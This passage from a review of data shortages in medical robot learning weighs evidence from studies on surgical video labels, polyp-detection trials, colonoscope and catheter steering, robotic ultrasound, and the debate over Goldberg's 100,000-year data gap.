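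Chen and colleagues trained policies on the same laboratory demonstrations, using either measured or estimated movements. The policies trained on measured movements lifted the tissue in ten of ten trials and picked up the needle in eight of ten. Those trained on estimated movements lifted the tissue in seven of ten and picked up the needle in six of ten. In some failures, the robot pushed the tissue away instead of lifting it, which is consistent with the depth error. Chen and colleagues call the results comparable, but ten trials per task are too few to rule out a large drop in performance.

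The conditions were also easier than in most surgical video. The endoscope stayed still, and the policies could use a second camera on the instrument. In an ordinary operation, the surgeon often moves the endoscope, which makes a stationary instrument appear to move. The method also requires a continuous view of the instrument, which tissue or other instruments may block.

To improve the matching, *SurgVIL* compares outlines as well as images, corrects the usual depth error and penalises sudden jumps between frames. Its average position error was 6.3 mm for a needle driver and 9.5 mm for curved scissors. The error may have been larger for the scissors because the team had to measure a pair by hand to build the computer model.

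Errors of this size would be enough to miss a cystic duct, but the labels can still be useful because they record changes in position. Suppose the estimated position is p̂ₜ = pₜ + b + eₜ, where pₜ is the true position, b is a constant error and eₜ is an error that varies between frames. The label is then

p̂ₜ₊₁ − p̂ₜ = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ)

Only the constant part of the position error cancels out when one frame's position is subtracted from the next. At 20 mm per second and 30 frames per second, an instrument moves 0.67 mm between frames, so a 1 mm change in the error over that interval would be larger than the movement. SurgVIL reports a position error of 6.3 mm but not the error in these differences, so its figure doesn't show how accurate the labels are.

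A network trained on measured kinematics can estimate movements more precisely. Turkcan, Samal and Kostic (2026), in *Surgical Kinematics from Monocular Video with Learned Articulated Motion Constraints*, tested one on 2,802 recordings from Open-H-Embodiment. In the main group of recordings, its position error averaged about 0.5 mm along each axis. The team shifted and rotated each estimated path to fit the measured one before calculating the error, so this figure excludes constant errors and can't be compared directly with SurgVIL's.

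On 70 further recordings from the same university, the error in the instrument's position roughly doubled to 1 mm, and the error in its angle rose from 9 to 24 degrees. The main recordings were also easier, because the team had kept only stretches where the instruments were visible and the tracking agreed with the robot's data. Turkcan and colleagues did not train a policy on the estimates. Their method could help a laboratory label more video from a robot it already records, but it may work less well on video from an unfamiliar hospital.

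### Whether surgical video improves a policy

SurgVIL tested whether approximate labels help a robot work on real tissue. The team used demonstrations on a silicone suture pad and short clips from existing surgical videos to train policies to pick up a needle. Some of the clips showed prostate operations on patients. The clips counted for half as much as the demonstrations in training because their labels were less accurate.

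The team trained three models, ACT, π0 and GR00T-H, and ran each 20 times on every surface. The table sums their results, excluding versions that also received the needle's position.

| Training data | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 phantom demonstrations | 48/60 | 11/60 | 6/60 |
| 1,000 phantom demonstrations | 50/60 | 5/60 | 5/60 |
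| 500 phantom demonstrations and 500 video clips | 44/60 | 25/60 | 12/60 |
| Same, with video action labels set to zero | 43/60 | 11/60 | 9/60 |

Doubling the number of phantom demonstrations did not improve results on the two tissue surfaces, where successes went from 17 in 120 trials to 10, a fall that could be due to chance. Adding the same number of video clips instead raised successes to 37. This is good evidence that the content of the recordings mattered more than their number.

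The improvement was clearest on pig organs, which looked more like the surgical videos. The gain on chicken in the table could be due to chance, but among the versions given the needle's position at the start, adding video doubled success from 11 of 60 trials to 22.

With the video labels set to zero, the policies succeeded on tissue 20 times out of 120, barely better than without the video. The SurgVIL team concludes that the policies learned something from the estimated movements that they did not learn from seeing more tissue. That is likely, but the test may understate the value of the images. A label of zero means "stay still", so 500 clips trained the policies not to move when they saw real tissue. A fairer comparison would use the clips to train only the part of the model that processes images.

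GR00T-H, which had already been trained on hundreds of hours of surgery, gained less from the video than ACT did. Its successes on tissue rose from 12 to 17 out of 40, while ACT's rose from 2 to 14. Video may therefore be most useful to developers who don't have a model already trained on surgery.

The team found a larger improvement for cutting the cystic duct or artery. Adding 700 video clips to 700 phantom demonstrations raised success on ex vivo gallbladders from 17 of 120 trials to 56. Half of these trials used gallbladders with incompletely dissected tissue or with the duct and artery in swapped positions, and success in those trials rose from 10 of 60 to 24.

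But the cutting video came from *ImitateCholec*, whose recordings show pig gallbladders that researchers had already dissected in a laboratory. Because the videos closely resembled the test, this result is weaker evidence than the needle experiment about whether hospital or internet video would help. The team also did not repeat the tests with extra phantom demonstrations or zero labels for this task. *ImitateCholec* includes measured kinematics, so training a policy on them could have shown how much the estimation errors reduced performance.

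Estimating movements also limits which videos researchers can use. They need a computer model of each instrument, and someone has to find the relevant few seconds in a long operation. SurgVIL covers two da Vinci instruments and two short tasks, so it does not yet apply to most surgical video.

### Learning how scenes change before learning to act

A model can also learn from movements without measuring them in millimetres, by compressing the change between frames into a short code called a latent action. *SurgTransfer* learns such codes from unlabelled surgical video and uses them to reproduce a movement in a different surgical scene. Its output is video, so a robot would still need examples that connect each code to a command.

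*WALA* (2026) makes that connection for general-purpose robots by training on labelled robot demonstrations together with unlabelled videos of people. Adding relevant human videos reduced the amount of robot data needed. Surgery may be harder because breathing, bleeding and camera movements also change the picture, and the code has to separate these changes from the instrument's actions.

Surgical WAM, the model developed by Bao and colleagues, predicts future images and robot movements with the same network. Its training has two stages.

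In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next frames of surgical video. The parts of the network reserved for movements stay blank, so this stage needs no action labels. Bao and colleagues took this stage from SurgWorld, an existing surgical video generator. In the second stage, the model trains on demonstrations with action labels and learns to predict the next images and movements together. During a task, it predicts 16 movements, carries out the first four, then predicts again from the new image.

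The team tested the model on four tasks in the SurRoL simulator, with 100 attempts at each. They trained both versions on the same 10,000 simulated demonstrations, starting from a model already trained on general video.

| Task | Without surgical video | With surgical video |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle | 96% | 99% |
| Move a peg | 66% | 86% |
| Pass a needle between instruments | 50% | 62% |
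| Move a peg using both arms | 42% | 64% |
| Average | 63.5% | 77.8% |

Surgical video helped on every task, but part of the gain depends on when training stopped. The table compares the models after 80,000 steps of the second stage. In a separate test of training length, that was the best stopping point for the version with surgical video, which succeeded in 86% of attempts. The version without it was still improving at that point and reached 79% after 160,000 steps. Comparing each version at its best reduces the gap from about 20 points to 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that surgical video speeds up learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final policy.

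Further training also made the version with surgical video much worse. Its success rate fell to 34% at 120,000 steps, then recovered to 56.5% at 160,000. Bao and colleagues think the model overfitted to the demonstrations and lost some of what it had learned from video.

The experiment doesn't show how many action labels video can replace, because the team kept the number of demonstrations fixed at ten thousand. That is more than five times the number in SutureBot, and collecting that many on a real robot would take a long time. Bao and colleagues report the same trend on real recordings from JIGSAWS, but give no figures. A stronger test would train the model on a few hundred real demonstrations and run it on tissue.

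### What video does not show

Even accurate movement labels would leave out how much force an instrument applied. Tissue that is twice as stiff needs twice the force to stretch the same distance, so a gentle pull and a hard one could look identical on video.

A model needs information beyond video to separate force from stiffness. *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation* (2026) cites earlier methods that combine images with data from the robot or with a model of the tissue's stiffness. In *Estimation of Tissue Deformation and Interactive Forces in Robotic Surgery* (2025), Annamraju, Chen and colleagues used a laboratory test bed to estimate force and trained an image model to calculate deformation. They estimated deformation and stiffness separately because the two aren't proportional.

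Better models could probably learn the usual stiffness of each organ from recordings that include force, then use it to estimate force from video alone. These estimates would be least reliable for inflamed or scarred tissue, where surgeons most need to know how hard they are pulling.

A policy may not always need the absolute force. *Observation-Referenced Tissue Deformation Forecasting with Tool-Driven and Residual Dynamics* (2026) fits a small set of physical parameters to a short stretch of surgical video, then forecasts how the tissue will move as an instrument follows a planned path. A model might make good forecasts by learning only how stiff areas are relative to one another. That could help a robot decide where to pull, but not predict how much force would tear the tissue.

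Video also leaves out many of the surgeon's reasons, though narrated teaching videos supply some. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) used 2,191 narrated videos to produce 76,061 training questions, discarding questions that language models could answer without the video. It also includes a test of 340 questions, which surgeons checked.

Surgeons who took the test answered 64.9% of the scored questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about the purpose of an action, the surgeons scored 35.1%. A model trained on SUREON's questions scored 40.5%, but there were so few questions of this type that the difference could be due to chance. Guessing would give about 14%, so the video contains some clues to the surgeon's purpose.

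The surgeons' low score suggests that much of the reason for an action is not visible in the video, but many of the clips lasted only a few seconds. Longer clips, scans and patient notes might help both surgeons and models. Better models could also learn which reason usually goes with an action, but they could not tell from video alone when a surgeon had acted for an unusual reason that left no visible trace.

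Anatomy behind an instrument is easier to recover if the camera has already recorded it. *TransGHOST* (2026), a system for eye surgery, finds a recent frame in which the hidden area was visible, aligns it with the current view and uses it to fill in the gap. It doesn't use areas that were also hidden in the earlier frame, so it can't reveal tissue the camera has never recorded.

A cystic duct buried in fat may not be visible in ordinary video. A model could predict its position from where the duct usually runs, but the prediction would be least reliable in patients with unusual anatomy, who are most at risk from a wrong guess. Surgeons can inject a fluorescent dye that the liver passes into the bile, which makes the ducts visible under a special camera. *Generative data augmentation for biliary tract detection on intraoperative images* (2025) warns that the dye can also spread to nearby tissue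 and make the ducts harder to locate. Where the dye works, matching dye images with ordinary video could train a model to detect faint signs of a duct that people miss. If the ordinary video contains no such signs, a better model won't find the duct either, and the surgeon will still need the dye, a scan or further dissection.

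## Is the shortage the same in endoscopy, catheter work and ultrasound?

Other procedures share some, but not all, of gallbladder surgery's data problems. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a long flexible tube. In catheter treatment, a doctor threads thin tubes and wires through the blood vessels while watching them on X-ray. In ultrasound, an operator moves a probe over the skin to see the organs beneath.

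| | Colonoscopy | Catheter treatment | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual record | Still photographs, sometimes video | X-ray images and sequences | Selected images and short clips |
| Who can label it | Endoscopists, helped by pathology results | Cardiologists and radiologists | Sonographers and radiologists |
| Operator's movements | Missing | Missing, though the X-ray shows the instrument | Missing |
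| Ease of simulation | Hard, because the bowel wall stretches and sticks | Easier, because vessels guide the instrument | Hard, but people can safely stand in for a simulator |

### Finding polyps

Software that points out polyps during colonoscopy only has to interpret the picture, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than most surgical AI. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomised trials involving 38,986 patients in total.

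Developers of endoscopy software have plenty of images to train it on. GastroNet-5M contains 4.8 million endoscopic images from about 500,000 procedures at eight Dutch centres, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*. That is about ten images per procedure, which suggests that most are photographs doctors saved for their records rather than frames from full videos. *Polyp-VSSD* (2026) extracted 1,451,670 images from more than 20,000 minutes of private endoscopy video for self-supervised pretraining. The model then learned to outline polyps from only 1,450 labelled images, about one for every thousand unlabelled ones.

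Routine care also provides information for labeling. Doctors usually remove the polyps they find, and a pathologist examines the tissue for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Someone still has to draw a box around the polyp in the image, but the pathology result provides a check that videos of gallbladder surgery lack. *woma* (2026), which presents a model for several endoscopy tasks, dropped polyps from its training data when the pathology result was "no polyp". Its data sources show that the supply of labels varies between tasks.

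| Task | Labelled data |
|---|---|
| Finding polyps | 66,116 frames with boxes and 99,174 normal frames |
| Recognising the part of the colon | 26,186 frames from 63 videos |
| Grading how clean the bowel is | 5,960 frames |
| Outlining polyps | 1,305 images |

Adenomas are also common, so a trial can measure a benefit with a manageable number of patients. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, planned to enrol 1,480 patients, which would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 8.4 percentage points. A trial to show that software halves bile duct injuries would need about 40,000 patients.

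The trial took place at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas. Among the 1,356 patients analysed, doctors found at least one adenoma in 58.5% of those examined with the software and 53.3% of those examined without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. Most of the extra adenomas were 5 mm or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was nearly the same in both groups (0.26 per patient with the software and 0.24 without).

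Results have been better elsewhere. In the combined analysis of 48 trials, with three of the systems, doctors found adenomas in 15% to 26% more patients than doctors working without software. The doctors' experience may explain part of the difference in results. In the Taiwanese trial, the detection rate of less experienced doctors rose from 47.9% to 58.0%, while the gain among senior doctors was not significant. A trial of 914 patients, with experienced doctors in German private practices, found no significant improvement, ReachMD reports. Another, at expert centres, found none in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

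It is harder to establish whether finding more small adenomas prevents cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of US health records in which the rate of cancers appearing between scheduled examinations was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. But the analysis was not a randomised trial, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall. Another drawback is that the software may lead to more repeat colonoscopies. In Taiwan, 10.4% of patients examined with it qualified for one after three to five years under US guidelines, compared with 7.2% of the others.

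More training images of ordinary polyps would probably do little to answer these questions. More images might help with sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter, rarer growths that can also become cancer. Doctors in the Taiwanese trial found them in 4% to 5% of patients, with no significant difference between the groups. Hsu and colleagues think the trial may have had too few cases to show a benefit, and two systems in the combined analysis appeared to improve detection of them.

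### Steering the colonoscope

A system that steers the endoscope needs data that colonoscopy doesn't normally produce. The doctor turns wheels on the handle to bend the tip, and pushes and twists the tube with the other hand, but an ordinary colonoscope doesn't log these movements. The video shows roughly how the tip moved, but not what the hands did. If the tube has formed a loop, for example, pushing it further may stretch the bowel without moving the tip forward. Open-H-Embodiment, by Nelson and colleagues, includes only 30 hours of flexible endoscopy with movement data, less than 4% of its total.

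In *ColoACT*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the long tube by building a robot that drives through the bowel on treads. It measures 24 by 20 by 34 mm and trails a flexible cable. The policy needs to output only two numbers, forward speed and turning speed.

The team steered the robot through pig colons outside the body and recorded 214 demonstrations, including recoveries and stretches where something blocked the camera's view. They used these to train a version of ACT, the model that did well at suturing in SutureBot. This version predicts 16 movements at every step, and the robot averages the overlapping predictions to steer smoothly.

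The colon's walls are wet and nearly featureless, which makes it hard to steer using camera images. Hu and colleagues therefore used a general-purpose program to estimate depth from each image, then calculated a map that highlights the ridges of the colon's folds. They tested three versions of the policy on four colons that were not in the training data.

| Input to the policy | Success in straight sections (48 trials) | Success in curved sections (40 trials) |
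|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Image and estimated depth | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Image, estimated depth and map of folds | 85.4% | 72.5% |

Success more than doubled without new demonstrations or sensors, because the depth and fold maps come from the same camera image. A small set of demonstrations can therefore produce better results when a model trained on other data handles part of the task. The full version also succeeded in 70% of right-angle turns and 60% of double bends.

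These trials were still very different from examining a patient. The test colons were about 60 cm long, less than half the usual adult length, and had no muscle contractions or blood supply. The trials in each column also used the same four colons, so they are weaker evidence about new patients than trials on 48 or 40 separate colons would be. A hospital could not easily add to the training data, because its doctors use ordinary colonoscopes, which move differently from this robot.

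Simulation has not made up for the shortage of data. Hu and colleagues chose human demonstrations partly because simulators can't accurately reproduce how the bowel wall stretches, sticks and slowly springs back against a moving robot. They also point out that researchers have tested many rule-based steering programs mainly on silicone models, whose shape is more regular than a real colon's.

*Contact-Aided Navigation of Flexible Robotic Endoscope Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did include soft tissue, in the form of a simulated stomach built from small connected blocks. The policy learned to steady the endoscope by pushing it against the stomach wall, and guided the tip to within 3 mm of its target. In the simulator the policy had access to the contact force, but most real endoscopes have no sensor for it. *StenoVLA-3D* (2026) tested a model for passing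 through narrowed parts of the gut, but only on recordings made in phantoms, which provide weaker evidence than running the model on a robot.

### Reading X-ray angiograms

During catheter treatment, the doctor routinely injects a dye that shows up on X-ray and takes a sequence of images, called an angiogram, to see where the vessels run and where they narrow. These images are digital from the start, as in radiology, but the public collections are much smaller than those for chest X-rays or CT.

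In *Vascular Anatomy-aware Self-supervised Pre-training for X-ray Angiogram Analysis*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled what they describe as the largest public collection for pretraining, with 171,478 X-ray angiograms of the heart's arteries from four existing datasets. They used it to train VasoMIM, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Vessels occupy little of an angiogram, so hiding random squares would mostly teach the model about the background. VasoMIM therefore hides more of the squares that contain vessels as training goes on.

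Pretraining greatly reduced the number of labelled images the model needed. With 100 labelled images, VasoMIM outlined vessels with a Dice score of 0.760. nnU-Net, a standard program with no pretraining, scored 0.759 with 1,000 images. With ten images, VasoMIM scored 0.698 and nnU-Net 0.527.

Those scores may be too high because they come from ARCADE, a public dataset that doesn't show which images belong to the same patient. Lau, Szyjut and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* that images of one patient could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. This could raise every model's score, so it affects the comparison between models less than the scores.

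Lau and colleagues built a dataset that keeps patients separate and covers a harder task, naming each section of artery as well as outlining it. The names come from the SYNTAX score, which cardiologists use to judge how complex a patient's disease is and to choose between catheter treatment and bypass surgery. Three specialists labelled 645 images from 106 patients at five centres. Three of the 25 SYNTAX sections were so rare that the dataset has no examples of them.

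The best single model had an average Dice score of 0.456, with 0.694 on the sections that matter most for survival and 0.273 on the small outer branches. On ten test cases, the specialists' outlines of the whole arterial tree had an average Dice score of 0.87 against a senior expert's. They disagreed mostly about how far to follow the smallest branches. The 0.87 score covers only outlining, so it doesn't measure how consistently people name the sections.

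The two teams reached different conclusions about the value of more data.

| | VasoMIM | SYNTAX study |
|---|---|---|
| What the team varied | Unlabelled images for pretraining | Labelled images for training |
| Largest amount | About 170,000 | About 450 |
| Task | Outlining vessels | Outlining and naming sections of artery |
| Effect of more data | Smaller gain from 40,000 to 170,000 images than from 10,000 to 40,000 | Still improving at the largest amount |

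VasoMIM's image set grew roughly fourfold each time, so the smaller second gain is a sign of diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that draws the outlines may limit performance, that some of the added images may be of poor quality, or that the model may be close to the highest score possible on these tests.

A shortage of patients could be another reason. About 93% of the images come from one dataset of 1,574 patients, with an average of 102 images each. If the team chose its smaller sets at random, even 10,000 images would have included nearly all the patients. Going from 40,000 to 170,000 images would then have added more views of the same arteries rather than new anatomy. The result doesn't show that images from another 5,000 patients would help little.

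In the SYNTAX study, every model kept improving with more labelled images, right up to the full set. Lau and colleagues gave each model the same number of training updates however much data it had, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect longer training. The best model did as well with half the data as most of the others did with all of it, so model design mattered too.

These results suggest that the main shortage for angiograms is expert labels. Pretraining may reduce that shortage. On ARCADE's own test of naming artery sections, VasoMIM scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best model without pretraining. But that test has the same possible overlap between patients, so testing VasoMIM on Lau and colleagues' dataset would be more informative.

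### Steering a catheter

Mechanical thrombectomy treats strokes caused by a clot in a brain artery. A doctor threads a wire and catheters from an artery in the groin or wrist up to the clot and pulls the clot out. The X-ray shows where the wire is, but not how far the doctor pushed or twisted the other end. Friction along the vessel can delay the tip's response or make it jump, so the image alone doesn't provide reliable labels for the doctor's actions. Nelson and colleagues list flexible endoscope robots, but not catheter robots, as a category in Open-H-Embodiment.

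Researchers have turned to simulation instead, and catheters suit it better than most surgical instruments do. A scan gives the shape of the vessels, which confine the wire to a narrow path. The operator can only push, pull or rotate each device, so controlling a wire and a catheter together takes four numbers. The policy also doesn't have to cut or stitch anything to reach the clot.

*Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation, Benchmark Environments and Simulation Framework for Endovascular Interventions* (2024) presents stEVE, an open-source simulator in which researchers can combine different vessels, devices and targets. stEVE converts each simulated procedure into feedback for reinforcement learning. Its benchmarks let teams compare policies on the same task.

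*Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning in a simulation of the procedure. This method works out what to reward from a demonstrator's movements, so it still needed some human data. The system guided the devices as far as the neck, and the study left the final stretch into the brain for later work.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to navigate that final stretch, which requires a thinner wire and catheter. The policy reached the target in 96% of attempts in simulated vessels it had not trained on, taking 7.0 seconds. The average force was 0.24 newtons, below the 1.5 newtons at which they propose a vessel might rupture.

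This is good evidence that a policy can work in vessels of a new shape, which a small set of human demonstrations might not cover. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the average force can be low even when a brief peak could tear an artery. The forces were also simulated, and real diseased arteries may be harder or more fragile than those in the simulator.

### What an ultrasound image leaves out

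An ultrasound image shows a thin slice of the body whose position depends on how the operator holds the probe. Tilting the probe by 10 degrees moves the slice by more than 17 mm at a depth of 100 mm. The machine saves the image but usually can't measure the probe's position or direction. It also doesn't measure how hard the operator pressed, although pressure can flatten a vein, push bowel gas out of the way or improve contact with the skin. A radiologist can often interpret the image without this information, but a robot needs it to find the same view.

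*UltraDP* (2025) used a fuller record to teach a robot to scan the carotid artery in the neck. The team recorded the ultrasound image, the probe's position and angle, the forces and twisting forces on it, and the view from a camera on the robot's wrist while a sonographer held the end of the robot's arm and guided it by hand. The artery was always in the centre of the recorded images, so the policy had no examples of how to find it again after losing it.

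Recent studies of abdominal scanning have used teleoperation. For *ForceU-VLA* (2026), two experienced sonographers used a robot arm to scan the liver and kidneys of ten people. They performed five tasks nine times on each person, which gave 450 demonstrations and about 100,000 synchronized time steps, all with force measurements. *US-VLA* (2026) collected 320 demonstrations and about 80,000 time steps from eight people, without force data. One of its harder views required the operator to turn the probe by 80 to 90 degrees and tilt it by 30 to 40 degrees.

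Both papers argue that their datasets are large enough because another robot model, ForceVLA, learned from 244 demonstrations. That comparison is not very convincing because people's ribs, body fat and organ positions vary, and ten bodies may be too few however many times the robot scans each one. But collecting more data is straightforward because ultrasound is painless and harmless. A laboratory can recruit healthy volunteers and repeat a scan until it has enough examples.

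Researchers may not need a robot to collect ultrasound data. *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* (2026) describes a handheld device that records the ultrasound image, a camera view, the probe's position and the contact force while an expert scans normally. It stores the probe's position relative to a landmark on the body, because the position relative to a robot's base is of little use for learning how to scan. The idea is similar to Yee and colleagues' sensors on keyhole instruments, but this device doesn't require living animals. If hospitals used such a device during routine scans, they could collect movement data from far more patients than any of these studies has.

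### What predicts a severe shortage

For systems that interpret procedures, the shortage depends less on the number of images than on how many are labelled and how often the thing to be found occurs. Polyp detection has many images and a pathologist's result for most removed growths, and in some trials about half of patients have a growth to find. Hospitals also have plenty of angiograms, but labelling the arteries takes a cardiologist's time, and the rarest artery segments may not appear in the data at all. Bile duct injuries are harder still because they are so rare.

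For systems that act, all three fields lack movement data from routine care, but they differ in how easily researchers can produce it in other ways. The shortage should be mildest in ultrasound, because people can be scanned repeatedly without harm. Catheter steering should come next, because a simulator can reproduce the shape of a vessel and the few movements a catheter can make. The shortage should be worst for steering a colonoscope, because researchers would not put healthy volunteers through hundreds of colonoscopies to train a robot, and the bowel wall is difficult to simulate.

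The evidence broadly fits this order. Ultrasound researchers already have demonstrations on living people, with force data, while the colonoscopy robot learned from dead pig tissue. Open-H-Embodiment has 54 hours of ultrasound and 30 of flexible endoscopy. Where catheter work falls is less certain. If policies trained in simulated arteries fail in real ones, the shortage will be as severe as in colonoscopy, because nobody can safely practise in a healthy person's brain.

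Keyhole surgery is harder to repeat safely than ultrasound and harder to simulate than catheter work. It still supplies most of the hours in Open-H-Embodiment because surgeons already perform many of these operations through robots that log their movements. A procedure can therefore avoid the worst shortage of movement data if doctors routinely perform it through a machine and the manufacturer shares the logs. Most colonoscopies, catheter treatments and ultrasound scans are still done by hand.

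## Is the shortage temporary or lasting?

Surgical robots already log their movements in millions of operations, but sharing those logs would not necessarily end the shortage. Nelson and colleagues expect pooled data and larger models to reduce it, as they did in other fields. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, one of their co-authors, expects learning-based methods to prevail eventually, but thinks engineered robots must first do useful work and collect the data. A more pessimistic view is that part of the shortage comes from medicine itself and will outlast any improvement in technology.

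### The case for pooling data

Models trained on large, varied collections of text and images have overtaken specialised ones, and they need less new data for each task. Nelson and colleagues argue that robotics outside medicine is following the same path. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from different robots. A model trained on them had a success rate about 50% higher on unfamiliar tasks than a version trained on one robot's data. Later projects trained models on tens of thousands of hours of data, and performance did not level off.

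Nobody could test this in surgery until researchers had pooled recordings from several kinds of surgical robot. GR00T-H's gains at suturing are the first evidence that it works there too. Its failures on pork clustered in a few steps, such as cutting the thread, so Nelson and colleagues think targeted recordings of those steps could prevent many of the failures. They conclude that the shortage is "not fully resolved" but that researchers can meaningfully reduce it.

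In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to develop as language models did, first by imitating very large datasets and then through reinforcement learning in simulators. He says collecting more web pages worked so well for language models because, once developers had removed the duplicates, almost every new page contained something new.

Archives of routine operations have less of this variety, so pooling should help most when it adds new hospitals, robots and procedures.

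### Where the 100,000-year estimate comes from

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings at the time was about one year long and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting an equal amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

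A rough calculation gives a similar figure for text alone. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token averages three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 / 250 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 86,000 years

The 780 hours in Open-H-Embodiment amount to about one month of continuous recording, or slightly less than a millionth of Goldberg's figure.

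The estimate assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as many hours of recordings as a language model needs hours of reading. Nobody has shown this, and an hour of video contains far more repetition than an hour of reading. Goldberg thinks robots may need even more data than language models because physical tasks are more complex, according to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

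The estimate also assumes that the rate of collection stays the same. If researchers collected one year of data in the first year and doubled that amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years during the 17th year. Goldberg counts only recordings from robots. He leaves out simulation and internet video because he considers both too imprecise for teaching robots to handle objects.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He uses the figure to argue that, until then, companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, which divides a task into parts such as locating an object, planning a path and controlling the motors. Engineers can test each part separately and replace it with a learned one when that works better. A robot built this way can start earning money early, and its recordings then improve the next version.

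His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest dataset in his estimate, but it covers a narrow range of work.

### Why some limits may last

A surgical robot can't practise by failing repeatedly on patients, whereas a robot learning to fold shirts can fail a thousand times and waste only time and electricity. Nelson and colleagues want future datasets to include failures deliberately, but researchers can stage those only on phantoms and dead tissue.

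Rare injuries also stay rare however many cameras hospitals install, and surgical recordings go out of date as instruments and techniques change. Even changes as small as instrument wear and replacement cameras seem to have worsened ACT's suturing, and a new robot is a much bigger change. Millions of old recordings without force data can't provide examples for a robot that senses force, and a new operation starts with no recordings.

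These arguments suggest that surgery will keep needing new data after other kinds of robotics have enough, and that some of that data will always be slow to collect. They don't show that learning-based AI must fail in surgery.

### What roboticists disagree about

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", with Goldberg as moderator. *Science Robotics* published a summary that August. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where three of the six work, sets out the debaters' arguments in *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

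Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for learning from data. Rus said physics-based models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Her team records people cooking while sensors measure their gaze, movements and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that programmers previously had to code by hand.

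Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that models remain important. Kaelbling warned that without them, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard pointed out that robotics has little real-world data, limited simulators and endless variation in tasks. Park said that knowledge of force and motion can also help engineers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining models with learning from data, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

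Inflamed tissue is hard to describe in equations, which supports Rus's position, but a policy could also fail suddenly near an artery, the kind of failure Kaelbling fears. Tedrake expected robotics to need both data and models, and said it was unsettled which would lead.

### How much robot data exists in late 2026

The amount of data has grown enormously since that debate.

| Collection | Hours | Length if played continuously | What it records |
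|---|---|---|---|
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | 1 month | Medical robots, real and simulated |
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's essay | About 8,800 | 1 year | Teleoperated robots |
| Human-1M, public part | 100,000 | 11 years | People, with head and hand tracking |
| Human-1M, whole collection | 1,000,000 | 114 years | Same |

*NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has released a tenth of its Human-1M dataset. O'Shei notes that recordings of hands lack a particular robot's touch signals and motor limits, so developers still have to translate the movements for that robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the model Dyna-2 was trained on a million hours of human video.

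These collections have helped robots learn new tasks from very few demonstrations. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which trained partly on the public part of Human-1M, succeeded in 71% of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95% after five. It completed 40 of the tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. Docca also describes robots that train in simulators to align gears and connect cables. These examples weaken Goldberg's 2025 claim that simulation is unreliable for handling objects, but Docca reports no tests on living tissue.

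More human video keeps improving predictions. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error in predicted robot movements fell steadily as pretraining grew from 100 to 5,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The model EgoScale trained on more than 20,000 hours, and its prediction error E fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours D:

E = a − b log D

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 100,000 hours to a million would help only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

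Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed, as the mistimed rabbit recordings showed. *Open-HumanWAM* therefore also measured the success of policies on a robot, and found that the variety of the video mattered as well as its length. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more human video improved predictions of wrist movements more than finger movements. This weakness may matter less in surgery, where instruments have jaws instead of fingers. Still, the result suggests that fine contact is harder to learn from watching people.

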